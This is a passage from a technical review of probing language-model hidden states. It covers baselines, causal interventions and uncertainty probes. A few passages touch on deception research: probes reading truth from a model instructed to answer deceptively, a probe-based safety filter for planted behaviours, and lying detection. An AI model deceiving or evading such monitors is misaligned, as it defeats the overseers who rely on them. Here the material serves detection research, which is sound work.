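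### Baselines in order of access

A more general remedy is to fit several predictors to the same labels, using the same split into training and test data, and to give each one more access to the model than the one before:

1. Text features, such as the length of the prompt, the years it mentions or its word counts. A common version, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that occur in few of the texts.
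2. A separate text encoder, which is a different frozen network that turns the text into a vector. A logistic regression on this vector shows how well a general-purpose representation of the text predicts the label.
3. The model's own output probabilities. For a question with two possible answers, the obvious choice is the logit margin, the difference between their logits. For longer answers, researchers use the average log probability of the tokens, or they ask the model whether the answer is correct and record the probability of "True", known as P(True).
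4. A probe on the hidden states.

The logit margin deserves special attention because it is itself a linear readout. If $u_{\text{YES}}$ and $u_{\text{NO}}$ are the weights the model uses to compute the two logits from its final hidden state $h_L$, the margin is

$$m = (u_{\text{YES}} - u_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h_L.$$

The margin $m$ has the form of a probe whose weights come from the model and whose threshold is fixed at zero. If the model can output only YES or NO and always picks the likelier one, it outputs YES whenever $m$ is positive. Computing the margin from the hidden state can lose information, and so can reducing the margin to an answer. A probe may therefore outperform the model's answers using only information already in the margin. If it also outperforms the margin, it is using information that the model's output weights miss.

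A probe's advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of TF-IDF, but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. With only 135 groups of problems, the 95% interval for the difference between the probe and the entropy predictor ran from −0.074 to 0.141.

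One can also add the hidden states to the baseline and measure how much the prediction improves. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for correctness probes on models that run the text through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to log probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153, but by only about 0.05 once the baseline included six features of the question. Because the predictors overlap, there is no unique way to divide the improvement between them, so the drop doesn't show that two thirds of the information in the hidden states concerned the question's difficulty. When the probe combined 24,576 hidden-state components with a handful of question features, it gave the question features almost no weight, so the study compressed the hidden states before adding those features.

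Adding the baseline to the probe tests whether the baseline has information the probe lacks. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), log probabilities added little to a probe for whether a sentence is grammatical. This alone doesn't show that the probe detects more than probability, because a linear regression could recover the log probabilities moderately well from the hidden states, so the probe may already have been using them. Better evidence is that the probe's scores correlated only moderately with the log probabilities.

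### The claim that models know more than they show

Many researchers use correctness probes because they suspect that hidden states contain correct answers that the output doesn't reveal. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They read the hidden state at the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about Connecticut's capital. The table compares the AUROC of their probe with that of the best output-based score in each case.

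| Model | Dataset | Best output-based score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | WinoBias | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Math | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe's lead is largest on WinoBias, which tests whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. Part of this lead might come from the text. If a model tends to err when the right answer goes against a stereotype, a classifier could predict its errors from the sentence and the answer alone. Comparing the probe with output probabilities can't rule this out.

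Orgad and colleagues also used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. For some kinds of error, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. But their transfer tests weaken the broader claim, because most probes did better than chance on datasets they hadn't been fitted to, though they rarely did better than the logits.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures whether a model knows more than its output probabilities reveal. For each question, the paper collects correct and incorrect answers and pairs every correct answer with every incorrect one. It defines the model's knowledge under a given scoring method as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is hidden if a method with access to the hidden states ranks the pairs better than every method that uses only output probabilities.

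One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B had two correct and four incorrect candidate answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, P(True) did so in five, and a linear probe did so in all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat all three output-based scores for every model and type of question. On average, its share of correctly ranked pairs was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In about 7% of the questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked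 that answer above every wrong one.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the probe to labelled answers, while the output-based scores had no fitted weights, so part of the gap may come from the extra training. The definition also compares the probe only with scores based on the model's output probabilities, but a separate text encoder trained on the same labels might rank some of the pairs correctly too.

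### A model that always says YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, built a test that let them measure every step from the text to the answer. The test used 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out in 20 subject areas, which made 600 arguments. The model saw an argument's premises and a candidate conclusion, and had to say YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. It saw each argument twice, once with the valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change of meaning, for a total of 1,200 trials.

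Qwen3-0.6B output YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A classifier based on how many words the conclusion shared with the premises had an AUROC of 0.759. A separate text encoder reached only 0.642, so more elaborate inputs don't always make a stronger baseline. The logit margin reached 0.887 with no fitting. A linear probe, tested on argument patterns absent from its training data, reached 0.964.

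Every margin was positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the answers were useless even though the margin could rank the conclusions well. Suppose that two valid conclusions have margins of 3.6 and 3.2 and two invalid ones have margins of 2.7 and 2.1. The model outputs YES for all four, although the valid ones rank higher. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.93 makes all four answers right. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold of about this size on 29 argument patterns and tested it on the 30th, repeating this for every pattern. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

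Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect: the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above the threshold to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the margins ranked the conclusions about as well as before. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90%, so reasoning probably did more than move the threshold. The bias towards YES was present before the model learned to follow instructions, which counts against the idea that training on human preferences created it.

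The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy when answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

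The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. This is also a failure in the output, but a user who can see the logits can avoid it without a probe.

The probe's high score doesn't show that the model checked each conclusion against its premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817. In 527 of the 600 invalid conclusions, the change switched the sentence between affirmative and negative, which can make it less plausible by itself. The evidence is stronger for conclusions in which two elements swapped roles, where the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

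### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues propose a way to find out why a model's answers are no better than chance. One compares the AUROC of the logit margin with that of the probe:

| Logit margin | Probe | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Wrong threshold | One fitted constant |
| Near 0.5 | High | Misaligned readout: the output weights miss the information | Access to the hidden states |
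| Low | Low | Nothing that a linear probe can find | None at this level |

Qwen3-0.6B's main problem on the logic task is a wrong threshold, though it also has a small amount of misalignment. The table doesn't cover every failure. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The margin still separated valid from invalid conclusions, but with the sign reversed, so adding a constant to it can't fix the error.

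A second task removed clues from the wording of the answer. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and the model had to classify a stated final position as right or wrong. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another route, so right and wrong positions had the same distribution. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again output YES every time. On routes of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues classify as a case with nothing to find. This is a useful check that their method doesn't always discover hidden knowledge. On routes of two or three moves, however, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704, so the margin beat the chance level of 0.5 by less than half as much as the probe did. This fits poorly with their general conclusion that most "hidden knowledge"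 is already in the logits.

The evidence supports that conclusion well for the logic task, but not as an explanation of earlier studies' results. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and both tasks used artificial English problems with one-word answers. Villuri and colleagues didn't apply their method to the factual questions that Gekhman and colleagues used. A wrong threshold can't explain the 40% gap, because adding the same constant to the scores of both answers in a pair doesn't change which one ranks higher. The gap could still reflect a poor choice of output-based scores. P(True), the score most like a logit margin, was always the best of the three and accounted for Llama's small gap.

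### When the form of an answer gives it away

Villuri and colleagues restricted the models to YES or NO because of an earlier experiment in which the models wrote the conclusions themselves. In that experiment, they fitted probes to predict whether the conclusions were correct and compared the probes with a classifier that used ten visible features of the answer, including its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, with correctness labelled by two large language models, the classifier had AUROCs of 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one. The probes had 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the two kinds of input gave no improvement.

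The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so the failure was visible in the text. Before the answer began, four features related to the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted correctness better than any probe did.

Poor labels made the probes look better than they were. The first labels marked an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, which 15.7% of answers did. The judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict definition. Keyword overlap depends on the answer's wording, so any hidden state that reflects the wording can help predict the overlap. With those labels, the probes scored 0.856 on new data and looked nearly as good as the visible features, which scored 0.870.

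These results show that when a model writes freely, a probe's success is weak evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness, unless the study also tests visible features of the answer. They don't rule out that hidden states contain this information. These models also failed in unusually obvious ways, and a classifier based on visible features would have fewer cues if a larger model wrote fluent but false answers.

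### When "correct" means "before the cutoff"

The wording of a question can also reveal the label. To get both right and wrong answers, a researcher might combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. The model will get most of the older ones right and most of the newer ones wrong, so a probe meant to detect correctness can succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

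*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* addresses this with ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions. It includes well-known facts from before the cutoff, obscure facts from before it, such as who won an acting award in 1968, and facts from after it. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events, so an older fact no longer guaranteed a right answer.

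The study compared each probe with four baseline classifiers that never saw the hidden states. The first used TF-IDF, and the second used simple features such as length and year. The third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added the category of well-known, obscure or recent. The table gives accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B and for the best baseline in each row. For the cutoff row, the study excludes the category from the baseline because the category would reveal the label.

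| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the commoner label | Best baseline | Probe | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 2.4 |
| Correct answer, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | 3.0 |
| Correct answer, obscure questions only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Before or after the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 3.0 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | 7.4 |

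On questions from before the cutoff, the correctness probe beat simple guessing by 32 points but the best baseline by only 3. That baseline is demanding because it includes a person's judgement of which questions are obscure, and without that judgement the gain would be 4.5 points. The probe's gains over the best baseline were about the size of the variation between test folds, so they are weak evidence of an internal signal.

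The probe that distinguished refusals from wrong answers gained more, but the comparison did not include the model's own output. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens most closely aligned with the probe direction were all versions of "as". The probe was applied to the last layer just before the first word of the answer, one linear step from the logits, so the logit for "As" might have predicted refusals about as well.

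The probe's advantage in predicting correctness varied by model. On PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best prompt baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Llama refused far more often, and refusals count as incorrect, but gains of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained with refusals excluded. The gain for Qwen3-4B was only 5.8 points on PopQA, so model size alone doesn't explain the difference. The study suggests that Llama's training is responsible, because it included examples of refusing questions the model would otherwise answer wrongly. Testing this would require varying the training within one model family.

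ConfabQA also has flaws that make small differences hard to interpret. An automated audit of 400 of its 488 questions about later events flagged 22 reference answers as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous. It also flagged 63 groups of near-duplicate questions. Nobody has verified the audit. The near-duplicates may have appeared in both the training and test data, which could help the baselines as well as the probe.

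### A case where the probe beats the text baselines

Some probes do much better than classifiers that see only the text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict what a user's request would require of a model with tools such as search engines and booking systems. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, as a booking does. A prediction counts as correct only if all three labels are right, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

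On 920 ordinary requests, probes on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Text baselines, which included word counts and a separate encoder, were right 83.3% to 86.0% of the time, so most of the task could be solved from surface cues.

Choo and colleagues then tested 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title makes a search of live inventory seem necessary, but the request already contains the answer. The probes were right on 58.2% to 62.3% of these requests and the baselines on 35.9% to 38.6%. The hidden states evidently contained information that the baselines could not extract from the wording. The probes' accuracy was also more than 30 percentage points lower than on the ordinary requests, so they probably relied partly on the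 same wording cues as the baselines.

A request's requirements depend only on its text, so a better text encoder could in principle match the probe. The result shows that the requirements are easier to read from these models' hidden states than from the tested encoder's vectors. It doesn't show that the hidden states contain information unavailable from the text. They might for a property like correctness, which depends on the model as well as the question.

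When asked to state the three labels, with four examples in the prompt, the same models were right on 54% to 69% of the ordinary requests, 25 to 38 points below their probes. Choo and colleagues call this knowledge "structured but silent". But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, and the comparison used the models' written answers instead of their logits. Fitting a threshold to each label's logit margin on the same 1,600 requests would show how much of the gap remains.

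## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that the hidden states contain information about a property, not that the model uses it. As Belinkov notes, researchers fit the probe after training the model, so the probe does not affect the model's output. The probe's accuracy measures a correlation between hidden states and labels.

A probe can find a property that the model doesn't use, just as a passenger can judge a car's speed from engine noise that doesn't turn the wheels. Removing the property from the model's internal state can test whether the model uses it, but the result can mislead if the removal also damages something else. A muffler quiets a car without slowing it, but a rag stuffed into the exhaust pipe would also stop the car, because it blocks the exhaust gases.

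A hidden state can contain information that no later layer reads, because the residual stream carries early layers' updates forward. Barez and colleagues call this information "leftover".

### Training data that make a property useless

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. From a large dataset, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 for training. Tense therefore couldn't help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then fitted probes to predict the tense of new sentences, half of them in the past tense.

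For one type of network, the probes reached 82.8% accuracy after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Results for the grammatical number of the subject and the object were similar. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

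In an artificial version, the networks only had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random later in the strings. Probes still detected whether a string contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance. Accuracy was lower on smaller networks, which suggests that spare capacity lets a network keep information irrelevant to its task.

The tense experiment wasn't perfectly controlled, because the rules for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the probe's labels only 89% of the time. The probes were also small neural networks rather than linear ones. But the near-identical scores are hard to explain if probe accuracy measures what a task requires.

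### Removing a direction

The most direct test is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, do this by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

If $h = (3, 2)$ and $w = (2, -1)$, then $h \cdot w = 4$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5$, so the formula subtracts 0.8 times $w$ and leaves (1.4, 2.8), whose dot product with $w$ is zero. Once every hidden state is altered this way, the probe gives them all the same score, and the rest of the model runs on the altered states.

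After one direction is removed, a new probe can often find the same property along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore fit a probe, remove its directions, fit another, and continue until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the last layer of BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. In this version of the test, BERT could see the words it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

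| Property | Directions removed, out of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
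| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing grammatical dependency caused the largest loss, 87 points, but removing 738 random directions as a control caused a loss of 82 points, so most of the loss came from deleting nearly the whole hidden state. The evidence that the model uses the property is much better for the 12 parts of speech, where removal caused a loss of 32 points and the control caused a loss of 4.

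Removing information about the 12 parts of speech also affected BERT's predictions for some kinds of words much more than others. When BERT had to infer hidden words from context, the removal lowered its accuracy on determiners such as "a" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences its predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final". Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%, so general damage doesn't explain this pattern.

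Random directions are a weak control for damage to related features, because a probe direction may also contain features that accompany the property, and a random direction is unlikely to contain much of them. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured this damage in BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", so a good intervention would change the model's record of whether "boy" is singular without changing its record of "keys". They checked both with separate probes fitted to other sentences. For every method, changing the target property more completely also meant more damage to the other property, and no method was reliable at every layer. Methods that replaced singular with plural, or the reverse, were far more reliable than methods that tried to erase the property.

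A model may use a property even if removing it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did not reduce its accuracy at predicting hidden words, but removing them from middle layers reduced it somewhat, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them earlier. The model may also have a second copy of the information, or a backup component that becomes active only when the main one fails. Ravichander and colleagues argue that if a model performs equally well with a property suppressed, it doesn't need the property. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may still have used it. Both claims can be true, because a model can use information it doesn't need.

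In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues by removing features from a model's hidden states. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe direction and, separately, by how strongly they influenced the logit margin between True and False. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

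The model still answered True or False every time, which counts against a general breakdown. But Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the margin, so a larger effect was to be expected. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from True to False. The features may therefore have favoured the answer "True" whether or not the statement was true.

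### Adding a direction and swapping states

A researcher can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state instead of removing the direction. If adding it changes the behaviour one way and subtracting it changes the behaviour the other way, later layers respond to it. Belinkov describes a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for the grammatical number of a sentence's subject to adjust a language model's hidden states. The adjustment hardly changed performance on ordinary text but improved it on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Simply damaging the hidden states would be unlikely to produce such a specific improvement.

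A large push along the probe's direction can move the hidden state outside the range the model normally produces, so the changed output may be a malfunction. Researchers should therefore also try pushes of the same size in random directions and check that the model's unrelated abilities still work. Even a result that passes these checks shows only how the model responds to an artificial state, not that it relies on the direction when nobody is steering it.

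Swapping uses values from real inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher saves a hidden state from the first prompt and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that state contains information about the location that later layers can use. To test a single direction $v$ of length 1, one replaces only the part along it:

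$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Swapping only the component along a direction $v$ can create an effect that neither prompt produces. Suppose that $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$, and that later layers use only the second component. That component is zero for both prompts, so replacing $h_B$ with $h_A$ doesn't change the output. But swapping along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $h_B' = (0, 1)$. The difference in the unused first component has changed the second from 0 to 1, which changes the output.

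Makelov and colleagues found such a direction inside an MLP in a task where a model completes a sentence with one of two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP state increased it by 8%. A larger effect than that of the whole state is a warning sign but not proof, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues validated by other means also had a larger effect than its whole state. They found the misleading direction by searching for a large effect on the output, which ordinary probe fitting doesn't do. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem.

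Removal, steering and swapping leave the model's parameters unchanged, but they alter its hidden states, so they go beyond passive reading. The researcher must be able to write to the hidden states while the model runs, and the altered outputs don't show its normal behaviour. A purely passive probe can support a prediction, such as a warning that a planted behaviour is active, but not an account of how the model produces that behaviour. Barez and colleagues consider such a prediction sufficient for a safety filter.

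### Repairing errors with a probe's reading

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied cases in which a model gives a wrong answer while a probe can read the right one. Each prompt listed eight nouns, each paired with an action word, then gave 64 random tokens and repeated one of the nouns. The model had to answer with that noun's action word. The pairs were new in every trial, so the model couldn't have memorised them in training.

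For each of 16 models, Ravulapalli and colleagues used 200 trials to fit probes, 200 to choose a layer and 200 for testing. Two models made too few errors to analyse. The probe identified the right partner in an average of 32% of the other 14 models' errors, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight action words. The figure ranged from 8% to 65% and was below 50% for most models. When the list stayed the same and only the queried noun changed, the probe's answers tended to change to match the new noun, so it wasn't just selecting a recent word.

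When the model answered wrongly but the probe was right, the information was present but did not determine the output. Comparing the probe's reading with the model's answer also helped detect errors. The AUROC of this comparison was 0.079 higher than that of the model's logit margin, but only 0.025 higher than that of its output entropy, and the interval for the second difference included zero.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then tried to repair the errors in eight models, with six pairs per prompt and a longer distraction. They computed the average hidden state $\mu$ for each correct action word in the training trials. Whenever the probe's reading $\hat c$ differed from the model's answer $e$, they added

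$$0.5\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

to the hidden state. This moves the state by half its own length, away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the probe's. The procedure doesn't use the correct answer to the test question.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Errors repaired, random direction | Errors repaired, correct answer supplied | Right answers kept |
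|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
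| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). Random pushes of the same length repaired far fewer errors, so the direction of the push mattered. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, replacing the probe's reading with the correct answer, which simulates a perfect probe, repaired only 18% of the errors, so the main limit there was the intervention rather than the probe.

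These controls show that the push causes the improvement, but not that the model normally uses the same direction to look up a pair. The models answered many of the training trials correctly, so the average state for an action word may partly reflect preparation to output that word. Pushing the state towards this average could then produce the word without involving the stored pairs. Ravulapalli and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the push changes the output.

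How well the method works also depends on the model and the layer. In a separate replication with a fixed layer, it repaired 25% to 59% of errors in four Pythia models but at most 19% in four small models from other families. Other groups had earlier tried to correct hallucinations and clinical errors in similar ways and failed.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also took the pair that the probe had read and wrote it into the prompt, just before the question. This raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average across six models, while inserting a wrong pair in the same format lowered it by 9.6. In this version, the probe only reads the model's internal state, and the added text makes the correction. But inserting the probe's pair lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct from 94% to 89%.

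### What a failed probe shows

When a linear probe fails, the property wasn't linearly readable at that layer and token position with that training data. The next layer's MLP may still be able to use information that a weighted sum can't read. Some early studies concluded from a failed probe that the model didn't represent the property at all. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model can't be using the information, which is too strong a claim for a linear probe.

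Ravulapalli and colleagues found a failure of this kind when a later instruction in the prompt replaced one of the pairs. When the model made an error in this setting, the probe did little better than picking an action word at random. The model may have lost the new pair, or stored it at another token or in a nonlinear form.

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can narrow down the explanations by trying other layers and positions and by fitting a small neural network to the same hidden states. If the network succeeds on held-out examples and fails on a control task, the information is probably present in a nonlinear form. The researcher can also use the same number of examples to fit a linear probe to a property of similar difficulty that is known to be readable. If that probe fails too, the cause may be too little data or a mistake in extracting the hidden states, and the first failure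 is weak evidence about the model.

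## Reading how likely an answer is to be right

A correctness probe can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe detects. But researchers use "uncertainty" to mean several quantities, and a probe trained to predict one may predict another poorly.

### Several quantities called uncertainty

The chance that a model's answer is right is separate from how much its answers vary in wording or meaning. An answer to "What is the capital of France?" may start with "Paris", "It's" or "The", so the first token is uncertain even when every version gives Paris as the capital. If the answers on different attempts are Naples, Rome and Berlin, they vary in meaning as well as wording. If the answer is "Lyon" every time, neither varies, but the answer is always wrong.

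A model's answer may be uncertain because the model lacks a fact or because the question has many good answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example, credited to Owain Evans, of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. There are 74 such numbers, so a model that can identify them could give a different answer every time and always be right. A model that picks integers from that range at random would also be right about three quarters of the time, even if it can't tell which ones are composite.

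Each quantity needs its own label:

| Quantity | Label for training the probe |
|---|---|
| Spread over next tokens | Entropy of the model's output probabilities |
| Spread over meanings | Entropy over groups of sampled answers that mean the same |
| Chance of getting a question right | Share of sampled answers that are right |
| Chance that one particular answer is right | Whether that answer is right |
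| Missing knowledge, as opposed to many good answers | Whether a better-informed model would be more confident |

Researchers rarely need a probe to measure the spread over next tokens, because they can calculate it from the logits. When a model's answers to a question vary, its chance of getting the question right differs from the chance that a particular answer is right. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) separates the two by sampling 20 answers to each question and adding the share of right ones to a regression alongside the probe's score. A probe that only recognised easy questions would add little to this regression. In the same study, a classifier with 202 surface features predicted poorly whether the model's second answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.585.

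### Before the model answers

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer (IK stands for "I know"), from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The loss on these copies is lowest when the prediction is 20/30, so the copies act as a single label of 0.67.

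The prediction came from an extra output attached to the model and read at the last token of the question. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model along with this output, so although it resembles a probe, the results don't show how much a probe could have read from the original model.

Their other main method, P(True), only uses a prompt about whether a proposed answer is true, so it doesn't change the model's parameters. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples mainly improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more for short answers than for long ones.

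The table shows how well the largest model's P(IK) predicted which questions the model could answer. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A lower score is better, and always predicting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Trained on trivia: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
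|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The four tasks are those in the first four rows, so neither version was trained on the word problems. The version trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic questions well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times as high as that of the version trained on all four tasks. On the last words of passages, the trivia version gave every answer a low probability and scored worse than a constant 0.5 would have.

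P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only questions without added context.

A classifier could do well on such tests by judging how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On 650 questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On 826 questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions only it got right, but only by about six points. They also trained each model to predict both its own results and the other's. Both models predicted A's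 results equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's results, the AUROC was 0.872 with B and 0.846 with A. Most of the success therefore seems to come from recognising difficulty, with a small part specific to the model.

### After a statement is complete

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) classified statements as true or false from the hidden state at the final word. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics, including cities, animals and companies. For five of the topics, they wrote true statements from a table of facts and made false ones by substituting a value from another row.

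Their classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Srey and colleagues cite the work as evidence that truth can be read linearly from hidden states, but results from a nonlinear classifier can't establish that.

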